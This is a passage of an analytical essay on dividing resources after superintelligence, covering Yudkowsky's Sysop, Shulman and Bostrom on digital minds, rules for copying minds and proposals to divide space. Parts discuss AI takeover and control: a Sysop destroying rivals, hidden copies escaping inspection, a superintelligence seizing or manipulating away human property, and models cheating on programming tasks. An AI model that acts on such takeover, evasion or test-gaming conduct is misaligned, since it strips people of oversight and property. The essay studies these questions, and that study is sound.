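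Brian Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself to find out what that thing did. The Sysop would only need to be as intelligent as the most complex being in its domain. After evaluating something new, it could store the result as a "recipe" to avoid repeating the work. He expected the cost to be fairly stable, like that of electricity or government today. Stored recipes would work well for standard machines but less well for minds, which keep learning.

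After Yudkowsky challenged him to show his figures, Leitl (2002) estimated in *Re: Post Singularity Earth* that the Sysop could hardly use much less than 90% of all available resources. He assumed that a mature civilisation already uses every atom and every joule, so monitoring always displaces something else. Its minds would act about a million times faster than people do now. Each would probably need its own warden, and the wardens would have to be considerably smarter than the smartest citizen, who could otherwise outwit them.

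Signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, so the wardens could never be fully synchronised, and keeping them even roughly up to date would use much of the communication capacity. Each warden would also have to model the whole world and sample many possible futures, because an action may not cause harm until years later.

Leitl called this an off-the-cuff estimate, and his reasons don't imply a particular number. Wardens would use 90% of the total compute if they needed nine times as much as the citizens they watch. That is believable if each warden has to predict the distant effects of everything its citizen does. If each warden needs only a hundredth of its citizen's compute, the wardens' share is about 1%.

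Yudkowsky denied that the Sysop would need such predictions. He argued that actions that violated other people's wishes should be easy to detect because they would require the use of those people's property. If someone wanted to do something so subtle that the Sysop could not tell whether it was good or bad for her, that was her "own lookout". Leitl had also considered a Sysop that altered people's motives, so that nobody would want to poke a neighbour's eye out. This would need much more computing, and Yudkowsky called it "pure evil" and unnecessary. In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had said he no more expected distant parts of a Sysop to develop conflicting motives than to arrive at different laws of arithmetic.

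Memory protection in ordinary computers supports Yudkowsky's point about prediction. A processor can stop one program from overwriting another's memory by checking permissions, without working out what either program will do later. But a simple permission check wouldn't stop a swindler who persuades a neighbour to sign away her hardware, because she has consented to the transfer. To prevent fraud, the Sysop would have to understand what people told one another.

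Yudkowsky also thought that, even if the 90% was right, having 10⁵¹ bytes instead of 10⁵² would feel to citizens more like a loss of 2%. This makes sense if the value of resources depends on their logarithm, since 51 is about 2% less than 52. Someone who had expected 10⁴² bytes might hardly notice having only 10⁴¹. With a minimum of 10¹⁷ bytes, her family would lose only about three of its 83 doublings.

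But the solar system would hold only about 10³⁴ minds at the minimum, instead of 10³⁵. Anyone who thinks each extra good life is worth as much as the last should count this as a 90% loss. Yudkowsky's reply works best while citizens have far more than they need, and population growth would eventually end that surplus.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Philip Goetz reached a similar range with a different argument. He guessed that if the sizes of minds follow a power law, in which a few are enormously larger than the rest, a Sysop at the top would use 20% to 50% of all computing matter. It might use 70% to 90% if it destroyed potential rivals to stay in charge. If the Sysop was not conscious, all the matter it used would be wasted as far as conscious life was concerned. His guess depends heavily on the power law. If there were six billion citizens of equal size, a Sysop a million times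 as large as each of them would use less than 0.02% of the total.

### What the authority would have to know

If the authority checked only who uses whose property, it would not detect someone secretly copying herself on her own hardware, because she uses nothing that belongs to others. How much the authority has to know about her programs depends on what it wants to limit.

A limit on each person's total compute requires the least knowledge. The authority must know where all the hardware is, who controls it and how much energy it uses, but not what the programs do. The limit also loosely restricts the number of minds, since each needs some hardware. If the smallest workable mind needs 10¹⁵ bytes, a citizen with 10⁴² bytes could run 10²⁷ minds, but only 10²⁵ if the smallest needs 10¹⁷ bytes.

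To enforce that minimum, the authority would have to know which programs contain minds and how many minds each contains. Memory and power use might not reveal this, because a weather simulation and a crowd of copies could use the same amount of both. A Sysop that ran the hardware could read every bit, but it would still have to recognise which programs were minds. It would also need to decide whether a very detailed character in someone's private simulation counts as a child, and whether two copies that constantly share their memories are two people or one.

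No general method can determine what every program will do. The authority would therefore have to forbid some harmless programs because it could not understand them, or risk letting some hidden minds run. It could allow only programs it had approved in advance, which would make checking easier but take away much of the freedom Yudkowsky promised.

An authority that did not run the hardware itself would also have to inspect it, and even honest owners might resist. Leitl points out that anyone who knows a lot about you can predict what you will do and exploit that, so it is useful to withhold crucial information. Refusing an inspection would therefore be weak evidence of secret copies.

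The minimum for children is therefore much harder to enforce than Yudkowsky's property rule. The Sysop would have to examine everyone's private computing closely enough to count the people in it, though it would not need to predict the effects of each new program years ahead, as Leitl's wardens would.

### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

In August 2001, Yudkowsky's colleague Brian Atkins said that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now preferred the term "Transition Guide". *Creating Friendly AI* describes a Transition Guide as a friendly AI of more than human intelligence that would have to decide whether to acquire power over the world and whether to use it.

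In September 2000, Yudkowsky called the Sysop scenario a logical consequence of giving an AI the goal of being friendly to people. By June 2002, he considered it logically separate from the problem of making an AI friendly. He had stopped discussing it, and wrote that he should never have raised "the damn subject" if it was going to prevent people from understanding his main ideas. He added that a friendly AI need not become a singleton, and that minds of merely human intelligence should not make that choice.

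Yudkowsky did not say the scenario was unworkable, and he was still defending singletons in 2008. Even in the post where he regretted bringing up the Sysop, he defended its method against Leitl, who thought absolute enforcement was evil whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too, and whether making slavery impossible would be worse than outlawing it imperfectly, as societies do now. His reply is strong when a rule is as clearly right as a ban on slavery, but weaker for a minimum endowment. Somebody has to choose the amount and decide who counts as a child, and people could not disobey a bad choice.

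## Shulman and Bostrom on sharing resources with digital minds

A minimum endowment would give each digital child enough to live on, but it would not settle how to divide the remaining resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom ask what humans would owe to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. His "utility monster" gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could one day build something like it.

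### More welfare from the same resources

The simplest reason digital minds might have a stronger claim to resources than humans is that they could need less to live. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. The same energy would support 120 months of life instead of one, which would be a strong argument for giving it to the digital minds in a shortage.

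Digital minds could also run faster. Since speed requires extra hardware, running faster would buy no more life per dollar than making copies. But an existing mind could spend a huge fortune to experience a thousand years in one calendar year, which matters even to people who see no value in creating new minds.

Designers might also make minds that enjoy life more. Boredom soon dulls most human pleasures, but a digital mind could be made not to get bored. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that its pleasures could also be stronger than any human's. Natural selection favored intense pain because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Designers wouldn't be bound by that difference and could make a pleasure as intense as the worst pain.

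If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could create a mind whose only desire is trivial, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Many people would doubt that this mind was doing well, but a virtual world could also satisfy ordinary wishes for friendship, knowledge and achievement with very few resources. Minds with extremely strong desires are harder to assess, because there is no agreed scale for comparing one mind's desires with another's. Under some methods that give every agent an equal say, a digital thermostat would count as much as a person.

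The best size for a mind is uncertain too. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare, but if it grows faster, a few giant ones would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the best.

The case for super-beneficiaries is fairly robust, because most theories of well-being allow at least one of these routes. But in 2022 David Mathers objected, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that the paper confuses two ways of outweighing humans. It counts fast reproduction as a route to super-beneficiaries, although being easy to copy does not make any one mind better at turning resources into well-being. He is right, and the distinction matters because a limit on copying could stop a trillion ordinary uploads from outweighing humanity, but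 would do nothing about a single mind that gained a trillion times as much from a kilowatt as a person does.

In a world with super-beneficiaries, a simple utilitarian would transfer everything to them and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most moral views don't demand this, and many forbid taking other people's property even to do more good. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that even ordinary principles can cause serious conflicts. Many people believe that a government should pay benefits without discrimination, that citizens should have equal political power and that everyone should be free to have children. These principles are hard to uphold together once citizens can copy themselves.

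Humans could instead claim a special privilege, much as states now do more for their own citizens than for needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution, because people have used similar claims to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. An appeal to social ties also would not exclude all AIs, because someone's AI assistant may be closer to her than a stranger on the other side of the world.

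### A very small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. To a utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that to an ordinary human it may be over 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because total resources would be so enormous.

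A rough calculation supports Shulman and Bostrom. Sandberg counts around 10²² stars within reach, and the Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity now uses. If humans owned every star, they would have about 10³⁵ times today's energy, and with 0.01% of the stars they would have about 10³¹ times. If the value of energy to people is proportional to the logarithm of these multiples, the smaller share is worth 31/35 as much as the larger, or about 89%.

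But to an upload who wanted to fill the universe with copies of herself, the split would be only about 0.01% as good as having everything.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares, with a weaker case for each larger one. The smallest would give everybody a fantastically good life. The next would give each person a quadrillionth of all accessible resources, which is about ten million stars on Sandberg's count. Eight billion people would together get 0.0008% of the total. The largest would give existing humanity control of perhaps 10%, which is 12,500 times as much. The figures are examples of a compromise, and nobody has derived them from a theory of fairness.

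Humans would also need the agreement to last after digital minds outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and who design their successors to want the same. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer consent like this, and note that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. In *Propositions*, they warn that consent does not reliably protect a mind, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. This is a weak objection to an agreement that gives digital minds 99.99% of everything, but it would be a strong objection to one that left them at subsistence.

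### Incomes and votes

Suppose a public fund pays everyone $20,000 a year. If the fund doubles in a year while the number of recipients doubles every month, the year ends with twice as much money and 4,096 times as many recipients. The payment per recipient falls to 1/2,048 of its original value, or less than $10. If a human needs $10,000 a year and a digital mind needs $100, the payment becomes too small for humans early in the second month and too small for digital minds in the ninth. Copying might then slow down, but the payment would already have been too small for humans for about seven months.

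Payments could rise for years before the collapse. Suppose the fund starts with eight billion humans and one upload, who doubles her numbers every month. After two years, she and her copies make up only 0.2% of the recipients, and everyone's payment has quadrupled because the fund has grown. The payment peaks after about two and a half years and drops below its starting level within another six months. After four years, it is about 1/2200 of its original size. A government that waited for payments to fall before limiting copying would have only a few months to act.

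Paying unequal amounts according to how much good the money does would not save the humans, because a year of life for a digital mind would take priority over a day of life for a human.

Elections could change even faster. In a town of 1,000 voters, 600 oppose a new data centre and 400, including one upload, support it. If the upload doubles her numbers every day, there are 256 of her after eight days, and her side wins by 655 votes to 600. Her opponents could copy themselves too, but then the result would depend on who could rent the most computers. Requiring new minds to wait a year before voting would make this more expensive, but she could still do it by starting a year earlier.

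She might not even have to support her copies afterwards. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are easy to count, but artificial persons might split into many duplicates and then merge again. There may be no clear answer to how many people such a system contains on election day.

### Four rules for copying

Shulman and Bostrom mention three possible rules for creating new minds. The authorities could issue a limited number of permits, require creators to provide enough money for their offspring's needs, or make creators share their votes with their copies. Hanson's tax on copies is a fourth possible rule.

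| Rule | Does it protect a shared income? | Does it protect elections? | Does it limit the number of minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Yes, if the quota is small enough | Yes, if nobody can collect many permits | Yes |
| Tax on copies | Yes, if the tax covers each copy's payments | No, because the rich can buy votes by copying | Only by making copies expensive |
| Endowment paid by the creator | Yes, if endowed minds draw nothing from the fund | No, for the same reason | Only until creators run out of money |
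| Votes shared within a lineage | No | Yes, if officials can trace lineages | No |

A quota hurts people who want copies but cannot get permits. If owners can sell their permits, poor people who want copies will probably lose out, while those who don't can make some money by selling. Employers could evade the quota by copying in secret or, if it counts only the minds running at one time, by reusing permits. An employer could use a single permit for a thousand short-lived workers in succession, deleting each one when a better version came out. Shulman and Bostrom already expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds, and this kind of quota would add to it. Counting every new mind toward the quota would stop employers from reusing permits.

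A tax on making copies could compensate everyone else for each new claim on the fund. If the fund earns 5% a year, a single payment of $400,000 would cover a copy's $20,000 a year indefinitely. The creator would pay at first, but if she borrowed the money and the copy had to repay it, the copy would bear the cost. Creators could avoid the tax by copying themselves in a country without one and sending the copies home over a network, or by claiming that a copy was only a backup.

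An endowment might cost the creator the same $400,000, but the money would go to the copy, who would then draw nothing from the fund. This would be hardest on would-be parents without savings, who could not have copies at all. If the amount depends on the offspring's needs, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, creators can save money by designing offspring who need very little. Yudkowsky's fixed minimum avoids this problem. Under either version, the law would have to stop children from giving the money back, as the Sysop would.

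*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the compute it needs to exist. This ownership would be inalienable, so nobody could persuade a child to give her hardware away. But somebody would have to supply the hardware for each new copy. If the copy's creator supplied it, the rule would amount to an endowment. If everyone else had to supply it, an AI could take their property by copying itself. The paper leaves open how to count agents that can multiply.

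Sharing votes within a lineage would remove the reason to copy oneself before an election. After eight days, each of the 256 uploads would have 1/256 of a vote. The original would give up most of her vote. A copy who later disagreed with her would have almost no political voice, through no choice of her own. A creator could evade the rule by altering her copies until officials no longer recognised them as hers. A company that trained new minds from scratch would have no vote to share, so the law would need a separate rule for them.

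Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why tracing lineages would be difficult. An AI's weights, instructions and memories can change piece by piece, and two copies can inherit different parts of the original. Copies may also have different interests. In one of their examples, one copy is told to book a traveller a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book the same traveller a flight to Copenhagen, and the two might cooperate or compete fiercely.

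They propose that the law should count "A-corps" instead of minds. An A-corp is a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, including compute, and people could sue it for damages. AIs that copied themselves inside an A-corp would have to run the copies on its resources, leaving less for the rest of the group. They expect registration costs and the capital that each new A-corp needs to discourage AIs from founding one for every copy. This seems plausible as long as a new A-corp brings no public money or votes. If each one received $20,000 a year, AIs could profit from founding more of them despite a modest registration fee.

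All these rules depend on finding hidden copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to private hardware, report only whether it found a crime, and then erase its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that owners could check it. This would ease the conflict between inspection and privacy, but only on hardware the authorities knew about.

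### What Bostrom and Shulman support

Bostrom and Shulman favour regulating reproduction but do not choose between these rules. They argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify one-person-one-vote. They also want rules to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives, because a profit-seeking company may lack a parent's sympathy for the minds it creates.

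Shulman and Bostrom add that a government might limit the political power of illegal copies, even though the copies have the same moral status as similar minds. This would reduce the incentive to create them, but it would penalise them for something their creators did.

Their proposals do not require a single world authority. They thought it was too early to call for government regulation of how digital minds are treated, given how little anyone knew. They advise the most ethically concerned companies and countries not to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind their competitors, and say multilateral action would be better. To enforce agreements, they suggest "treaty bots", AIs that rival powers could build together to uphold a treaty permanently.

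Some of these problems need much less coordination than others. A country can decide alone who votes in its elections and who receives its benefits, as long as it also decides which digital immigrants become citizens. The collapse of equal incomes and votes is therefore a good reason for national laws on copying, but a weak reason for a singleton. A country would need help from others to prevent copies made abroad from lowering wages or claiming unowned resources.

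### Freedom to copy and claims to exist

Any limit on copying restricts the freedom of existing minds. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits with a thought experiment in which people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would restrict births, because otherwise a few people would bankrupt the welfare system by having enormous numbers of children they could not support. If those restrictions would be fair to humans, similar limits on copying could be fair to digital minds.

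The argument for restricting copying is convincing when creators leave the costs to others. It does not justify stopping an upload from copying herself if she gives every copy a full endowment and claims no extra votes. Stopping her would require another reason, such as Bostrom's worry about which kinds of mind will multiply.

Rights for AIs would make this conflict more common. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's, who cannot vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord, and they call this wrongful disenfranchisement. Forethought sees a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over by giving them more legitimate power. Having a million Emmas share a single vote would reduce that danger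 but leave each of them nearly as powerless as before.

Whether a limit also wrongs the minds it prevents from existing depends on population ethics. On a strict person-affecting view, morality is about people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create someone wrongs nobody. This view implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people reject. On the total view, every extra good life makes the world better, and failing to create super-beneficiaries could be a catastrophe. Shulman and Bostrom are drawn to a compromise that sets aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if there is probably a better use for those resources.

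A compromise could be easier if some parties received their share later. Bostrom and Shulman note that, on the total view, good lives count equally whenever and wherever they happen, so its supporters could have most of their share in distant galaxies in the far future. These supporters might then lose little from a limit on copying near Earth for the first few centuries, but they might lose nearly everything if a singleton that nobody could overthrow made the limit permanent.

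### Which systems have claims?

Shulman and Bostrom's argument from well-being assumes that digital minds have welfare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says such minds are still largely hypothetical, and that it is easier to tell which systems seem to matter morally than which really do. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) is more hopeful because many rival theories of consciousness have compatible criteria, so there would be a fair degree of agreement that a system meeting most of them was conscious. The status of systems that met only a few would still be unclear.

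Mistakes in either direction would be serious. Giving 99.99% of all resources to minds that felt nothing would create something like Bostrom's world of mindless outsourcers, while giving nothing to minds that did feel might mean neglecting most of the population.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar try to avoid the question of consciousness. They follow the political philosopher John Rawls, who defined a person as someone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of the good life. They argue that an AI could have both without feeling anything, although they do not think any current system has both. They would count such an AI as a person with valid claims on society, but would not give it the same set of rights as a human, because it could copy itself, merge and live indefinitely.

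A government could accept that every copy is a person without giving each one a full vote, so it helps to separate whether a mind has claims from what those claims are. But the argument also makes the problem of sharing larger, because if personhood does not require feeling, even unconscious copies could claim a share of the resources.

According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would deny legal personhood to AI systems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a range of political and civil organisations have endorsed, says that nobody should design AI systems that would deserve personhood. If every developer complied, that would avoid most of the dispute over AIs, but it would not settle what to do about uploads, because a faithful enough copy of a human brain would presumably have whatever makes the original a person.

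## Dividing space among its heirs in place of a single ruler

A government that keeps sharing out resources must keep deciding which minds count and how much each should get. It could instead divide everything unclaimed once and let people inherit, buy and sell from then on. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann suggest doing this with space. They call the idea "Inheritance Day" and take it from the engineer Eric Drexler, who described it in 1986. They wrote the paper for the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with nanotechnology and AI. The paper is undated, but its latest references are from 2017.

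### An equal share for everyone alive on one day

On a chosen day, every living person would receive an equal share of all the resources in the universe that nobody yet owned. The shares would be permanent and tradable. There would be no second distribution, so people would provide for their descendants out of what they had. If there are 10²² stars within reach, as Sandberg estimates, eight billion people would get more than a trillion stars each.

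Owners could sell a small part of their share immediately. A trust would hold the rest and release it gradually, as rich parents often arrange for young heirs, because almost nobody has experience managing such wealth and many would make terrible early mistakes.

The purpose of dividing space is to give people an income after their skills have lost their value. Peterson and her co-authors expect advanced AI to do all work better than people, in an economy growing so fast that capital earns extraordinary returns. Anyone with capital would do well, but many people have none. Taking it from its present owners would provoke opposition, and repeated redistribution also seems to reward those who have the most children. Unclaimed stars have no owners to object, and deciding in advance who gets them would also prevent the race to claim them that Hanson describes.

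An equal share of space is hard to define because people will disagree about how much a distant star is worth. Two people can divide a cake by letting one cut and the other choose, but nobody has a practical version of this method for eight billion people and a universe. Peterson and colleagues mention Poland's privatisation after communism as a possible model. Competing funds managed state companies there, and 27 million people received vouchers.

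Trade could correct some mistakes. By the Coase theorem, if titles are clear and trading costs nothing, people will trade until nobody can gain without someone else losing, regardless of who owned what at the start. That outcome could still be very unequal. Trading would also become slow once the owners moved apart, since an offer and a reply between stars 1,000 light years apart would take 2,000 years.

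If each copy counted as a person, an upload who doubled her numbers every day after the announcement could, with her copies, outnumber eight billion humans after 33 days and receive about half of everything. Setting a cutoff date before the announcement would prevent this. Copies made after that date would have no claim on anyone else's share, which is an advantage over giving everyone an equal income. But secure property rights did not prevent poverty on the crowded station, and they would not prevent it here. A family that doubled 40 times would have about one star per member, and Drexler's rule would not require parents to give their children even that much.

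### Why not design a goal instead?

Peterson and her co-authors reject the alternative, a single powerful AI with a carefully chosen goal. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They think it is fairly safe because it has no overall goal. The designers of a ruling AI would have to work out what humans really want, which philosophers have argued over for thousands of years, and the technology might be ready before they had an answer. Peterson and her co-authors cite Karl Popper's view that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

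Those who favor dividing space would rather avoid the worst futures than aim for the best one. They cite the United States Constitution, whose framers chose to divide power between rival institutions even though this made government slower.

They also argue that anyone who can give an AI the right goal could use the same ability to stop it from taking over. This doesn't quite follow, because designers need control over their own AI to give it a good goal, but keeping power divided also requires someone to control what everyone else's AIs do.

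*Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets and democracy even for a future of large-scale space colonisation. It points out that nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen that a coal miner's successor might be an ultrasound technician, yet liberal institutions found new work for people through successive technological revolutions. This record is good evidence about economies that need human labour, but weaker evidence about one that doesn't, which is the case Inheritance Day is meant for.

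### From equal shares to a few owners

Suppose two people start with equal holdings. One person's grow by 5% a year and the other's by 3%. After 200 years the ratio between them is

(1.05 / 1.03)²⁰⁰ ≈ 47

Now suppose that one person in a hundred gets the higher rate and the other 99 get the lower one.

| Years after an equal start | Ratio between a fast and a slow owner | Share of everything held by the fastest-growing 1% |
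|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 7 | 6% |
| 200 | about 47 | 32% |
| 300 | about 320 | 76% |
| 400 | about 2,200 | 96% |

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, responds to an argument that if everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers, everyone will earn the same return and existing inequality will stay fixed. The same reasoning would seem to keep people equal after Inheritance Day, but only if they also save at the same rate. If two owners both earn 5% and one reinvests all of it while the other spends two fifths, their holdings grow at 5% and 3%.

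The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think this would matter far more after full automation than it does now. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to be useful. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can do the work, this correction stops, because owners can keep adding capital without running short of labour.

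They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is about 0.75 for wealth in the United States and, by their estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they suggest the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. Unequal saving and returns would push it higher. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

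Investors might well earn unequal returns. Some of the best investments are open only to large investors, and Trammell and Patel cite figures showing that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They acknowledge that AI could narrow the gap by pooling small savings or by making private firms easier to value. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machines that make their workers more productive.

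Inheritance Day would improve on this starting point, because everyone would own some of the resources that were about to become valuable. But wealth on Earth would still be unequal, and the rich could buy other people's stars. Drexler liked that his scheme rewards the frugal, and it is hard to complain if someone who spends two fifths of her income ends up with less than a neighbour who saves it all. Her own wealth would still have grown about 370-fold after 200 years at 3% a year.

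This defence weakens once every star has an owner and the total can no longer grow. If two owners then start with half of everything each, a ratio of 47 to 1 between them means that one has fallen to about 2%. It also matters who wins, because over a long enough time nearly everything would go to owners who reinvested almost all their income and spent almost nothing on music, friendship or anything else they enjoyed. They could outgrow Bostrom's eudaemonic agents by saving more, without stealing from them.

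### Rules that would slow it down

In the example, a yearly tax of about 1.9% on the faster owner's wealth would slow its growth to 3% and hold the ratio steady. Trammell and Patel argue that a highly progressive tax on capital or its income will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been. They say the tax would have to be global. The authority collecting it would have to value property everywhere and be stronger than its richest taxpayers.

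*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post on LessWrong, proposes forbidding people to sell their shares of space. It responds to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments should handle the arrival of superintelligence. According to the post, the scenario ends with tradeable claims to space, and some people buy other people's galaxies. The post objects that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long. Poorer people would therefore die sooner, even if everyone was very rich by present standards.

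Its historical warning is Russia. After the Soviet Union fell, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners within a decade. Peterson and her co-authors' trust would slow such sales but not stop them, since people could sell everything once they had received it.

A ban on sales needs only a registry and courts that refuse to recognise sales and can identify disguised ones, such as a thousand-year lease or a loan secured on a galaxy. It would give everyone a permanent minimum, although fortunes made from the shares could still diverge. But someone who would prefer a comfortable century on Earth to a galaxy she will never see could not make the exchange. The post defends this restriction by comparing it to the law against selling oneself into slavery. That comparison is strong for the resources someone needs to live a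 long life, but it seems strained for the rest of a trillion stars.

The post also suggests leaving most of space unallocated for now. People would first divide everything within 1,000 light years, then later divide each further shell, also 1,000 light years thick. The reachable universe extends about 15 billion light years, so the first division would allocate less than one part in 10²¹ of its volume. Future people could correct earlier mistakes, but only if an authority could keep everyone out of the later shells until they were divided.

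Rights could also expire. If every title lasted a century and then returned to a common pool, nobody could build a permanent empire of stars. But an owner whose title was about to expire would have a strong incentive to use up whatever she could first, much like Hanson's colonists at an oasis. The authority would also need a permanent power to evict owners whose titles had expired.

Expiring titles and later shells both bring back the problem of counting people, because copies made since the last division would claim shares in the next. A commenter on the post raised this, and its author answered that clones of one person could count as a single entity. Officials would then have to trace lineages, which would involve the same difficulties as sharing votes among copies.

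### Would anyone respect a title to a galaxy?

All of this assumes that property rights survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. Alexander addressed his January 2026 essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, to well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a permanent underclass. He puts rule by a few oligarchs on "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance for everyone. Even then, he says, people would be fine, because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so at worst they would each own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

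If one donor owned 1% of the reachable stars and split a tenth of them equally among eight billion people, each person would receive more than a billion stars. But the recipients would depend on the donor to keep a promise that nobody could enforce.

*On owning galaxies*, another LessWrong post, disputes the assumption that galaxies would have owners at all. It argues that property has always rested on somebody's ability to use force. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligence that could keep the universe for itself would have little reason to hand it over because of an entry in a government database. Even if it respected contracts, it could talk people into signing everything away. Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but that agreement would not automatically cover humans. A benevolent AI might see no reason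 to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

Alexander replied in the comments that he considered the survival of property only one possible outcome. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI ends up hostile. But companies now try to make their models follow a written specification, which is roughly to serve users, obey national law and defer to the company. If that method succeeded, the new order might develop from the existing one. The people in charge would mostly be rich and have little time to invent another system. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him alone would need his alignment staff's help, and Alexander noted that several of OpenAI's previous alignment teams had criticised their boss, left and founded competitors.

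One reader replied that models which cheat on programming tasks have not absorbed their specifications. Another asked what would stop a whole company, rather than one executive, from turning its AI against everyone else. The post's author pointed out that under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as enforcers of the law. A model that followed it might refrain from stealing but would not necessarily defend anyone's galaxy against a thief. Alexander conceded that present models are not fully aligned. He claimed only that if people survive, it may be because this approach eventually worked.

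*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, collects similar objections. Yudkowsky compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka says property has not historically been robust to changes of this size.

Another argument is that AIs might find it worthwhile to respect people's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that under present law humans and AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would have something to lose from a conflict. This is plausible while humans can supply things AIs need. Once human labour is worth almost nothing, people would mainly have their property to offer, and an AI strong enough to take it would gain less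 by trading for it.

The critics seem right that a title is worth nothing unless someone powerful upholds it. Alexander gives a believable account of why a government or company might do so at first. But many of these titles would be to galaxies that no ship could reach for millions of years, so the commitment would have to last that long.

### A monopoly without theft

Someone could also come to own nearly everything before there were any property titles to respect. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could end up with more than 99% of global output without attacking anyone. His argument relies on accelerating growth, and he describes his conclusions as tentative.

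Accelerating growth can turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two countries are alike except that one is six months ahead. If both double their output every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as large. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Just before the end of the second year, the leader finishes its ninth doubling while the follower is still completing its second. The leader then has about 99% of their combined output, although neither has taken anything from the other.

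Growth could not keep accelerating like this. When the leader reached the limits of its land and energy, the follower could catch up, unless the leader had already claimed the resources the follower would need. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming unowned resources in the solar system. Shulman estimates that a country that claimed 1% of the energy in the rest of the solar system would have 20 million times as much as everyone could ever collect on Earth.

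An early launch would have a similar effect further out. If a country launched probes at 0.99 of light speed ten years before anyone else, rival probes travelling at 0.999 would not overtake them for about 1,100 light years, but would reach more distant places first.

Other countries could try to interfere. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* sets aside military intervention to concentrate on the economics. A commenter on the paper thinks even a small nation could succeed if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be hard to meet, because rivals would have a strong motive to act early against a country about to outgrow them. The commenter adds that spying would become harder once AIs had replaced the people who might leak secrets.

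Inheritance Day would have to come before any country could claim the solar system alone, because that country would then have little reason to accept an equal share.

### Is enforcement already a singleton?

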